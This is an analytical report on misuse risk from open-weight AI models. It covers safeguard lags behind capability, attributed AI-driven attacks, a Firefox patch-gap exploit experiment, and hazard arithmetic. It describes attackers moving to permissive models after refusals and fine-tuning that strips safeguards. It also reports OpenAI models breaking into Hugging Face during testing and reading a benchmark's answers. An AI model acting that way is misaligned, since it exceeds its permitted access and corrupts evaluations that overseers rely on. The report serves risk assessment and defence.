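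For at least three months, people have been able to download a model as capable as Opus 4.6 that helps build exploits. This holds under every choice in the table. At the level of Mythos Preview, the conclusion depends on accepting GLM-5.3 as a match.

It is less certain that safeguards take longer to arrive than capability. If closed models met the exploit-development standard only on June 9, the safeguard lag was at least 142 days by October 29, which is longer than the 131-day capability lag for GLM-5.2 but shorter than the 172-day lag for Kimi K3. There would still be an exposure period in both cases, but part of the problem would be that closed developers were slow too, since closed models of the same capability would have lacked the safeguard for their first 124 days.

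### Why capability arrives without the safeguards

Several causes could explain why open-weight developers have copied offensive capability but not the protections around it. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other, and the evidence for some is indirect.

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable to improve Kimi K3. Distillation would pass on capability without filters, because the model being trained learns from the answers and not from the program that checked them.

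The Decoder argues that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

This pattern fits distillation but does not prove it. A company that had done little training on exploits would get similar results. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable, which was public for three days in June and then again from July 1, about 18 days before Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users. Older Claude models had been available for much longer. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia chips, which would be another reason for its progress.

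Distillation is a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's gains. According to eWeek, Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the kind of work that filters remove from closed models' answers, more than doubled in two months. The explanation of the gains is Z.ai's own, and it does not rule out that Z.ai used closed models to create some of the practice tasks.

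**Published methods.** Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is easy for exploits. In CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, a model succeeds if its code crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one, according to Epoch AI. There is no evidence that Z.ai trained on CyberGym, but a developer could build similar tasks from public records of flaws.

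Researchers also publish safeguard methods, including designs for Anthropic's filters, so publication alone cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that refusals have no equally simple check, because the right response to a request for an exploit depends on who is asking.

GLM-5.2's safeguards protected its own users more than other people, and Z.ai published coding results for the model but no safeguard results. Both facts suggest that customers reward capability and their own safety more than protection against misuse, though neither is direct evidence of what customers asked for.

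Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is some evidence against pure indifference. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

**Cost.** Computing costs explain little, since the cheapest filters and training-data filtering each add less than 1%. Lost usefulness matters more, because security professionals want some of the abilities that safeguards block or remove. Customers' objections therefore account for much of a safeguard's cost, which makes cost hard to separate from demand.

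**What weights can hold.** This explanation has the strongest support. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and also screens requests and monitors the model's work, but only the training is included when someone downloads the model.

Closed models depend on the same outside protections, as their ExploitBench scores with the filters off showed. So even an open-weight developer that copied Anthropic's refusal training exactly would probably fail the exploit-development standard.

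This does not prove that better refusals are impossible, because closed developers have little reason to train a model to refuse all exploit work when their filters can block it selectively. Testing Z.ai's own service on the exploit tasks that the downloaded weights never refused would help to separate the causes. If the service blocked those tasks, the missing refusals would more likely reflect the limits of safeguards built into weights than Z.ai's priorities, and the reverse would be true if it helped with them.

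## Observed misuse and defensive use of open-weight models

Since June 2026, anyone with suitable hardware has been able to download a model that helps build exploits. This adds harm only if people use the model in successful attacks that would have failed or done less damage without it. Investigators documented several AI-driven attacks in 2026, but they have not publicly confirmed that any of the best-described ones ran on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no host could have seen or stopped the attack.

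### Attacks and how investigators attributed them

The largest reported effect comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware. DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are customizable. However, TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, so closed models might have supported part of the increase. Other causes may also explain some of it.

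The best-attributed case is much smaller. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who worked alone and used DeepSeek to run attacks autonomously. Unit 42 could identify the model because the AI agent had accidentally exposed the attacker's files, including its own session logs, on the internet. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three organisations and unauthorised commands on 11 other systems, but the attacker carried out these thefts and commands by hand. DeepSeek chose its targets within minutes but failed to break into any of them.

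This attacker did not need open weights, because the requests went through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have filtered them or closed the account. The attacker had also tried American models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and OpenAI disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards the most permissive model. The case is therefore better evidence about weak controls on a hosted service than about the effects of publishing weights.

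In other cases, investigators could tell that AI was involved but not which model. In July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents to take more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers used open-source AI models. But the two tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which connect a model to tools and direct its work. An open-source framework can run a closed model. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, could not determine which model was behind it (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, and Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describe two extortion attacks in which the model was also not identified.

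| Attack | Main evidence that AI was involved | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft from Taiwan's government | An online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files | Unknown |
| Extortion through a company database | Commands that included written reasoning, and a failed login corrected in 31 seconds | Unknown |
| Ransomware at UK schools | Retries 40 to 101 seconds apart, however large the change | Unknown |
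| Break-in at Hugging Face | Many thousands of automated actions across short-lived environments | OpenAI's closed models |

An investigator who assumed that every untraceable AI attack used open weights would have misclassified the break-in at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026, it thought the attacker might have used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which broke in while OpenAI was testing them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models also read the answers to ExploitGym, the attack-development benchmark.

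There is less evidence outside cybersecurity. By July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, using at least 11 tools. That total does not separate open-weight from closed models. Criminal cases also take months or years to become public, so few public cases would yet involve models released in 2026.

There appears to be no public case of a biological attack aided by an open-weight model. This is only weak reassurance, because serious attempts are rare even without AI. If they happened once every two years on average, about 61% of years would have none.

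### What private use hides

Developers of closed models can count misuse because they keep records of it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used such records to classify 13,873 actions from 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the accounts were used to work on malware, while only 54 were used to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

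The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratings measure how much Claude helped and how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the data are not a full count of misuse.

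Nobody can compile similar figures for privately run copies of open-weight models, so the public record exaggerates the share of misuse that involves closed models. Suppose 100 attackers use a closed model and 100 run an open-weight model privately. If the closed model's developer catches 50 of the first group, and investigators identify the model in only two of the private cases, the public record will contain 25 times as many closed-model cases as open-weight ones.

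Misuse of an open-weight developer's own service can also stay hidden. Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. Google does publish such reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described attackers' growing use of AI in late 2025 for reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that by November 2026 the group had also seen attackers use teams of AI agents to speed up intrusions.

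Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that providers' logs used to deter attackers, because the logs would reveal their methods and targets if the provider later discovered them. GLM-5.2 removed this risk for attackers because it was capable enough for long attacks and could run privately.

If Saxe is right, skilled attackers should have started to disappear from closed developers' records after June 2026. Anthropic's data ends in March, too early to test this. Even if later data showed fewer skilled attackers, the cause would be hard to identify, because stricter filters could also drive them away.

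Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it for hacking, according to a security consultant quoted by Axios in June. But the consultant also said that much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks was poor and that attackers did not yet have the skills to do what they wanted. These comments predate the more capable GLM-5.3, which was released in August.

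### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 tested what an attacker could do, which is easier to measure than what attackers are doing. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fixed code becomes public before the update reaches users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours to build an attack in an offline copy of the browser's environment. They counted an attack as working if visiting a web page was enough to make a user lose a file from their computer.

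GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

All six tests succeeded. If they had been fully independent, the true success rate would be at least 61% with 95% confidence. They were not, because the attacks on the most recent versions all depended on the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, so later versions may be harder to attack.

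The $1,000 figure also leaves out earlier work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and building the test environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. An attacker would have to pay some of these preparation costs once but could then attack each new version for much less.

The experiment also does not show that criminals are doing this. A real attacker would also have to bring victims to the page, avoid detection and use what they stole. The model built each attack, but Epoch AI's staff are more skilled than the hacker they were imitating. They did not run the same test with a closed model or a human expert, so the experiment cannot show how much cheaper GLM-5.3 made the task.

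Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, but these failed. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

The experiment provides some evidence on why open-weight models lack safeguards against exploit development. Ament and colleagues used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, and none of the providers, including the model's developer, Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. Their requests stated no malicious purpose, so an openly criminal request might have had a different result. Still, Z.ai could have run any filter on its own service, so the lack of protection there cannot be due only to the limits of what a developer can build into downloadable weights.

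### When closed models refuse defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is the clearest case of an open-weight model helping a defender after closed models refused. Claude Opus and Fable refused to help, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The analysis didn't send stolen passwords or other sensitive data off those servers.

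Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the incident shows open-weight models increase safety by making cyber defence easier. He notes that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help, and an open-weight model did help. He also accuses closed developers of exaggerating the dangers of open weights to win favourable regulation.

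The incident supports the first part of that argument. A defender who needs to analyse an attack immediately has a good reason to keep a private model ready, and confidentiality would be a reason even if closed models never refused requests. GLM-5.2 also has support from outside this incident. Axios reports that the security company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier cybersecurity work.

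One incident cannot establish that publishing weights makes people safer overall, because it does not show how often open-weight models help defenders compared with attackers, who can download the same files. The break-in by OpenAI's models was also an accident during testing, so it is not evidence of how well closed models' safeguards prevent misuse by outsiders.

Closed developers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance, without removing their filters. Vetting could have given Hugging Face access to Claude for the analysis, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to another company.

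### Repairs during the head start

Early-access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak have also let defenders use the months before open-weight models catch up. The first defenders got Mythos Preview 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

They found more than 10,000 flaws, but that is not the number repaired. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's developer has written a fix and users have installed it. Saxe wrote in June that defenders had fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers had exploited new ones, but gave no figures. Organisations that install updates slowly would benefit less from these fixes.

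As the Firefox experiment illustrates, every public fix can also point attackers to the flaw it repairs. Before GLM-5.3, few attackers had the expertise or model access to turn a fix into an attack quickly. Now a developer that publishes fixes before shipping them may briefly expose users to attack each time. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week, but if a fix is public for seven days before its release, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack has five days to use it.

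Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them into releases faster. They also recommend not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. These measures would help against any capable model, including ones people have already downloaded.

### Whether only added harm should count

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk of open weights should be judged by how much they add to the misuse already possible with closed models or older tools such as web search. If an attacker uses an open-weight model in 50 successful attacks but would have managed 40 without it, the marginal harm is 10 attacks.

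Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. The Firefox experiment provides material for each of them:

| Step | Attacks during Firefox's patch gap |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Someone uses a public fix to attack users who do not yet have the update |
| Assess the risk without open-weight models | Few attackers had the time, expertise or access to frontier models |
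| Assess existing defences | The browser's own protections and weekly updates |
| Show the added risk | GLM-5.3 broke six of six versions for about $1,000 each |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against | Developers can shorten the gap, but probably not remove it |
| State the uncertainty | No known real attack, no test of a closed model, and failure against Chrome |

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found only weak evidence of marginal risk for several of the seven kinds of misuse they reviewed. They cited automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, but expected assessments to change as models and defences changed. The 2026 evidence justifies a higher estimate of the marginal risk for building exploits. GLM-5.3 can do work that previously required rare skill or a closed frontier model, and Anthropic's filters block the public from using its models for that work.

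Evidence from real attacks is weaker. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* compares seven incidents, including the Taiwan attack, and concludes that AI made familiar techniques faster without changing them much. The added harm could still be large, because faster attackers can try more targets. An attacker who breaks into 1% of targets has, on average, one victim after 100 attempts and ten after 1,000, with no improvement in technique. TeamT5's findings fit this pattern and involve groups that, according to Bloomberg, use AI far less capable than the best. Better safeguards on the newest open-weight models would do little to prevent that kind of misuse.

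Other cases suggest that open-weight models add little harm. The attacker Unit 42 described did all the confirmed damage without DeepSeek's autonomous attacks. Lee also describes a contractor group for Chinese state agencies that scanned foreign networks on an industrial scale from 2018 to 2026 with software built by human engineers. Groups like this could do a great deal of harm even without open-weight models.

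The marginal-risk argument therefore still makes sense, but a low estimate from 2024 is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk in cyber operations. In biology and terrorism, the public cases are too few or too poorly attributed to support either a high or a low estimate.

Small marginal risks can also add up, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each raise expected harm by 5% together raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends first setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. If browser makers closed most of the patch gap, for example, the next open-weight model would add less risk even if it were better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

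## How the gap changes an estimate of cumulative risk

A small yearly chance of catastrophe can add up to a large cumulative chance over several decades. That total depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet, and on how that rate changes over time. The rate can rise as open-weight models become more capable and fall as defences improve.

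*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to pace AI development, gives the standard way to turn a hazard into a probability. Over a short time, the probability is about the hazard multiplied by the time, so a hazard of 0.5% a year means roughly 0.04% in a month. For longer periods, one adds up the hazard over the whole time and uses this formula:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T))

Here H(T) is the cumulative hazard up to time T, and exp(−H(T)) is the chance of reaching T without a catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of 0.1 gives a 9.5% probability of catastrophe by T, and a hazard of 3 gives 95%.

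If H grows without limit, a catastrophe is eventually certain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), H stops growing at about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, because the calculation assumes that the danger ends when a period of rapid AI development does. Those figures concern AI development in general, not the misuse of open weights.

### Three illustrative cases

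Suppose the misuse of open-weight models creates a hazard of 0.5% a year today. This figure and the rates of change below are arbitrary numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates.

| Hazard from today | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% | 100% |
| Halving every five years | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Growing continuously at 10% a year | 3.2% | 27% | 99.9% | 100% |

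In the constant case, H after 20 years is 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. In the growing case, it is 0.005 × (e² − 1) / 0.1, or about 0.32. In the halving case, H never exceeds 0.005 × 5 / ln 2, or about 0.036.

Whether the hazard rises or falls soon matters more than its starting level. If the halving case began at 1% a year instead of 0.5%, the eventual probability of catastrophe would be about 7%, still less than the constant case reaches in 20 years. But after five years the probabilities in the three cases differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, and in all of them there has most likely been no catastrophe, so nobody could tell which case they were in by counting catastrophes.

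Even if the hazard keeps falling, its total over time, H, stays finite only if defences improve fast enough. If the hazard took five years to halve the first time, ten the second, twenty the third, and so on, each period could add the same 0.017 to H, which would then grow without limit.

### Whether old models still count

The effect of the lags on H depends on whether misusers need the newest open-weight models (a flow model of risk) or can keep using old ones (a stock model). In both cases, each capability level's contribution to H is its hazard multiplied by its exposure period.

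In the earlier example with four dates, that period lasted 9 months for the flow, ending when better-protected models arrived, and 25 months for the stock, ending when defenders finished their repairs. The table uses a hazard of 0.5% a year for both.

| Scenario | Added to H in the flow model | Added to H in the stock model |
|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 0.0038 (9 months) | 0.0104 (25 months) |
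| Protected models arrive four months sooner | 0.0021 (5 months) | 0.0104 (25 months) |
| Defenders finish four months sooner | 0.0038 (9 months) | 0.0088 (21 months) |

In the stock model, only better defences reduce the existing exposure, and all three cases above can arise. Suppose defenders remove half of the existing hazard every five years. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, they remove about 0.07 percentage points a year. The hazard stays constant if new unprotected releases add the same amount, and grows if they add more. If every later release is well protected, the hazard halves every five years, but the models already released still create a cumulative 3.5% probability of catastrophe. In a flow model, the hazard would instead drop to zero once the protected models had replaced the others.

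The most useful evidence for choosing between the flow and stock models would be the age of the AI models used in real misuse cases. Attackers switching to each new release within weeks and abandoning the old one would favor the flow model, while continued harm from old weights would favor the stock model. There is some evidence of such continued harm. TeamT5 linked a large rise in attacks to groups whose AI was far from the best available. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

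Whether risk is better modelled as a stock or a flow probably depends on the field. A model that can exploit last year's software flaws becomes less useful as people install updates, so cyber risk may be closer to a flow. Biological knowledge doesn't expire like this, so the stock model suits biological risk better. Biological defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA work against both old and new models.

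Both models assume that risk builds up with time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calls this state risk and distinguishes it from step risk, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. The open-weight equivalent of step risk would be a burst of attacks just after a release, before users have installed fixes. Shortening the exposure period from nine months to five would do little to reduce the harm from a burst that ends within three weeks. Delaying the release would help only if defenders used the extra time.

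### Why the two lags are not interchangeable

If the capability lag and the safeguard lag both shrink by two months and the closed-model dates stay the same, the exposure period begins two months sooner but lasts just as long. The risk can still rise, because defenders have less time to prepare.

Suppose defenders start repairing flaws when a closed model reaches some capability, work at a steady pace and finish after 12 months. The hazard from open-weight models is proportional to the share of flaws still unrepaired.

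| Exposure period | Average share unrepaired | Equivalent months at full hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 to month 10 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Month 4 to month 8 | 50% | 2.0 |

The exposure lasts four months in both rows, but the risk is 50% higher in the second. In the stock model, the exposure would last until the repairs were finished in month 12, and the risk would rise by 78%.

A shorter capability lag gives everyone the capability sooner, including people who run private copies, while a shorter safeguard lag helps only against people whom the safeguards stop. GLM-5.3's safeguards would not stop anyone willing to alter its weights or download an altered copy.

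If safeguards stop 20% of misuse and the hazard is otherwise constant, getting safeguards two months sooner saves the equivalent of 0.4 months of full exposure, while getting the capability two months sooner adds two months. UK AISI's estimates of the capability lag in cyber fell by two to three months between 2025 and mid-2026. To offset that, safeguards would have had to arrive 10 to 15 months sooner. The 20% is invented, but the true figure may be even lower for the most dangerous misusers, who have the most reason to remove safeguards.

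Safeguards that survived tampering would change this calculation. If they stopped 90% of misuse, a two-month improvement would cut exposure by 1.8 months, almost as much as a two-month shorter capability lag would add.

### A steady gap with a growing hazard

A capability lag that stays at six months can look reassuring, but the open-weight models at the end of those six months are more capable every year. If the hazard that comes with frontier capability grows at a continuous rate g, and open-weight models follow L years behind, then:

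Hazard from open-weight models = hazard if they were at the frontier × e^(−gL)

If the hazard doubles every year, g is 0.69, and a six-month lag keeps the hazard at 71% of what it would be with no lag. Losing the lag would raise the hazard by 41% once, while each further year of progress with the lag unchanged would raise it by 100%. At the 10% growth rate from the third case, losing the lag would raise the hazard by 5%, and a year of progress would raise it by 10.5%.

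Nobody knows how closely hazard follows capability. It might rise suddenly when models can complete a whole attack, or level off because attackers lack money or laboratory skill. Wallace and colleagues raise one way hazard could grow even if the lag of the largest models stays the same. They write that if progress continues at its recent pace, even small open-weight models may reach the level at which OpenAI considers a model highly dangerous. Many more people could then run such a model privately, because they would no longer need a server.

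### Published estimates for biology

Researchers have published estimates of the yearly probability of a biological catastrophe, and the formula can convert these into cumulative probabilities. None of the estimates isolates the effect of open weights.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given background by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. The sixth number in the estimate is the number of deaths. The paper compares today's baseline with a scenario in which AI makes another 10% of science graduates able to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning.

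In that scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the yearly probability rises only sevenfold, partly because the newly capable people are on average less likely to try than trained biologists. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower figures. The scenario assumes nobody takes new precautions, so it fits an open-weight model without its safeguards better than a closed model with filters.

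Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, includes the published estimate that comes closest to addressing open weights. Experts considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and then the same scenario with three precautions: frontier models had to be closed, their developers had to protect them against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

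| Estimate | Yearly probability | Over 20 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 3% |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0% | 18% |
| Righetti's reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% | 11% |
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | 0.3% | 6% |
| Williams and colleagues, with AI help | 1.25% | 22% |
| The same with all three precautions | 0.4% | 8% |

The precautions remove most of the added risk, but the survey gives only their combined effect. DNA screening, which would work even if everyone had open weights, could account for much of the drop, or closing the weights might account for most of it. The definitions also differ, since the experts' figures include accidents and Righetti's cover only deliberate attacks.

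The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than any plausible effect of a few months' lag. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, which gives a cumulative risk of between 3% and 94% over 20 years.

New evidence can also change the estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe an eight-week randomized trial with 153 novices. Some of the AI models in the trial had their biosecurity safeguards removed, as someone misusing an open-weight model might do. Three core laboratory tasks were completed by 5.2% of the novices with access to AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could explain. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet.

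After seeing the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If the annual risk stayed constant, the cumulative risk over 20 years would be 4% at the lower estimate and 13% at the higher one. The completed trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

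A survey question about all AI risks gives a rough check on the 0.5% annual risk used in the three cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, there is a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Spread evenly from now until 2100, that is about 0.14% a year from all AI risks combined. A constant 0.5% a year from open-weight misuse alone would give 31% by 2100. For disasters of that size, 0.5% is well above what most of these experts would estimate.

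### Published estimates for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm, in dollars, from publishing a model's weights. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks for ransom, and that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more. If 60% of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

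Adding up all ten gives $67.9 billion a year. They then multiply this by a number for each way of releasing the model.

| Access to a model like Mythos Preview | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

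By these figures, each month that such a model is available as open weights instead of behind filters costs about $8 billion. But the multipliers are the team's unsourced guesses. The multiplier of 2.0 for open weights is the same for every kind of attacker, although state hackers and petty criminals probably gain very different amounts from a private copy.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. It comes from a UK AISI test in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs, but the network had no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues got only 8.4% when they multiplied the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. Using that figure for both kinds of attack on large companies would lower the public-API total to about $52 billion.

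Even a model that never completed the simulated attack would cause an estimated $49.9 billion of harm through a public API. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes, so it hardly depends on the advanced skills that the cyber capability lag measures.

The total is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. The most damaging attack on the list, a compromise of a whole country's systems, causes $10 billion of harm, and Anterola and colleagues assume that more than one a year already succeeds without AI. AI adds such attacks at a rate of 0.024% a year through a public API, or about 0.05% with open weights. Their calculation mostly covers common crime, so converting it into a hazard would require separate evidence on rare, much larger attacks.

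*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles uncertainty more carefully. It covers nine attack scenarios and simulates thousands of combinations of inputs to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Nine security experts took part in estimating how much AI helps, but Anterola and colleagues note that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. AI models produced the other estimates, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

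### Which inputs the data can supply

| Input | What public evidence offers |
|---|---|
| When a capability reaches open weights | Good dates for cyber, few for biology |
| How long a safeguard is missing | Minimum periods for stated standards |
| Number of people who try to misuse a model | Records from some closed developers, almost nothing for private copies |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Simulated networks and one laboratory trial |
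| Harm per success | Rough totals for cybercrime, little for catastrophes |
| How quickly defenders remove the danger | Many reports of flaws found, few of flaws repaired everywhere |

The lags supply only the first two rows. They can show that a hazard started earlier or lasted longer, but not how large it was. If the capability lag fell from six months to four, an analyst could calculate the extra exposure to within a few weeks but still not know whether to multiply it by a hazard of 0.01% or 1% a year.

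The last row matters most in the stock model, and there seems to be no good estimate for it. In the calculations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure concerns the development of AI, and the last row requires a comparable one for a year of work on defences against open-weight misuse.

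It is also hard to estimate how much a missing safeguard increases risk. To replace their guessed multipliers, Anterola and colleagues would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often monitoring fails to detect misuse and how often outsiders take over legitimate accounts. Some of these figures may not be public.

### Subtracting the benefits to defenders

Open-weight models also help defenders, so an estimate of their effect on total risk needs a negative term:

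Net change in hazard = hazard added by misuse − hazard removed by defensive use

Suppose all other sources of catastrophic cyberattack create a hazard of 1% a year, misuse of open-weight models adds 0.5 percentage points, and defenders who use the same models remove 0.3. Over 20 years, the probability of a catastrophe would be 18% without open-weight models, 26% with misuse alone and 21% with both effects. If defenders removed more than 0.5 points, publishing the weights would make people safer overall.

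The negative term should count only help that defenders could not have got elsewhere, just as the positive term should count only harm that attackers could not have caused by other means. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help would count at least in part. A bank that chose GLM-5.2 because it was cheaper than an equally good closed model would add nothing to the term, unless the saving let it check more of its software.

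A benefit must also be of the same kind as the harm it offsets. Fewer phishing losses do not offset a higher chance of an engineered epidemic. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefit to zero in their main estimate, then tested the effect of defensive AI preventing up to 75% of the added low-skill crime. At 75%, the total for a public API fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion, but the $18 billion from more skilled attacks did not change.

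Timing also affects the balance. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so a few months of good defensive work can lower the hazard for years. But attackers may benefit first, because fixes take time to reach users.

### The least guarded model

Because misusers can switch models, H depends less on the average quality of safeguards than on the safeguards of the least guarded model that is capable enough. If four comparable models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth refuses 10%, the average refusal rate is 81%, but anyone who finds the fifth model is refused only 10% of the time.

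Suppose three equally capable open-weight models are equally popular with misusers and together create a hazard of 0.6% a year. Their developers can add safeguards that always work, but 80% of the misusers these safeguards block switch to a model without safeguards.

| Models with safeguards | Remaining hazard per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60% |
| One | 0.56% |
| Two | 0.52% |
| All three | 0% |

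The third developer accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reduction. A developer could reasonably conclude that its own safeguards would make no difference. If all three reasoned this way, the hazard would stay at 0.6%. In the stock model, older unprotected versions would also have to be too weak to serve as substitutes.

The 80% is invented. Unit 42 described an attacker who turned to DeepSeek after running into OpenAI's safeguards, so switching does happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often. Some misusers will not know which model is most permissive or will lack the hardware to run it.

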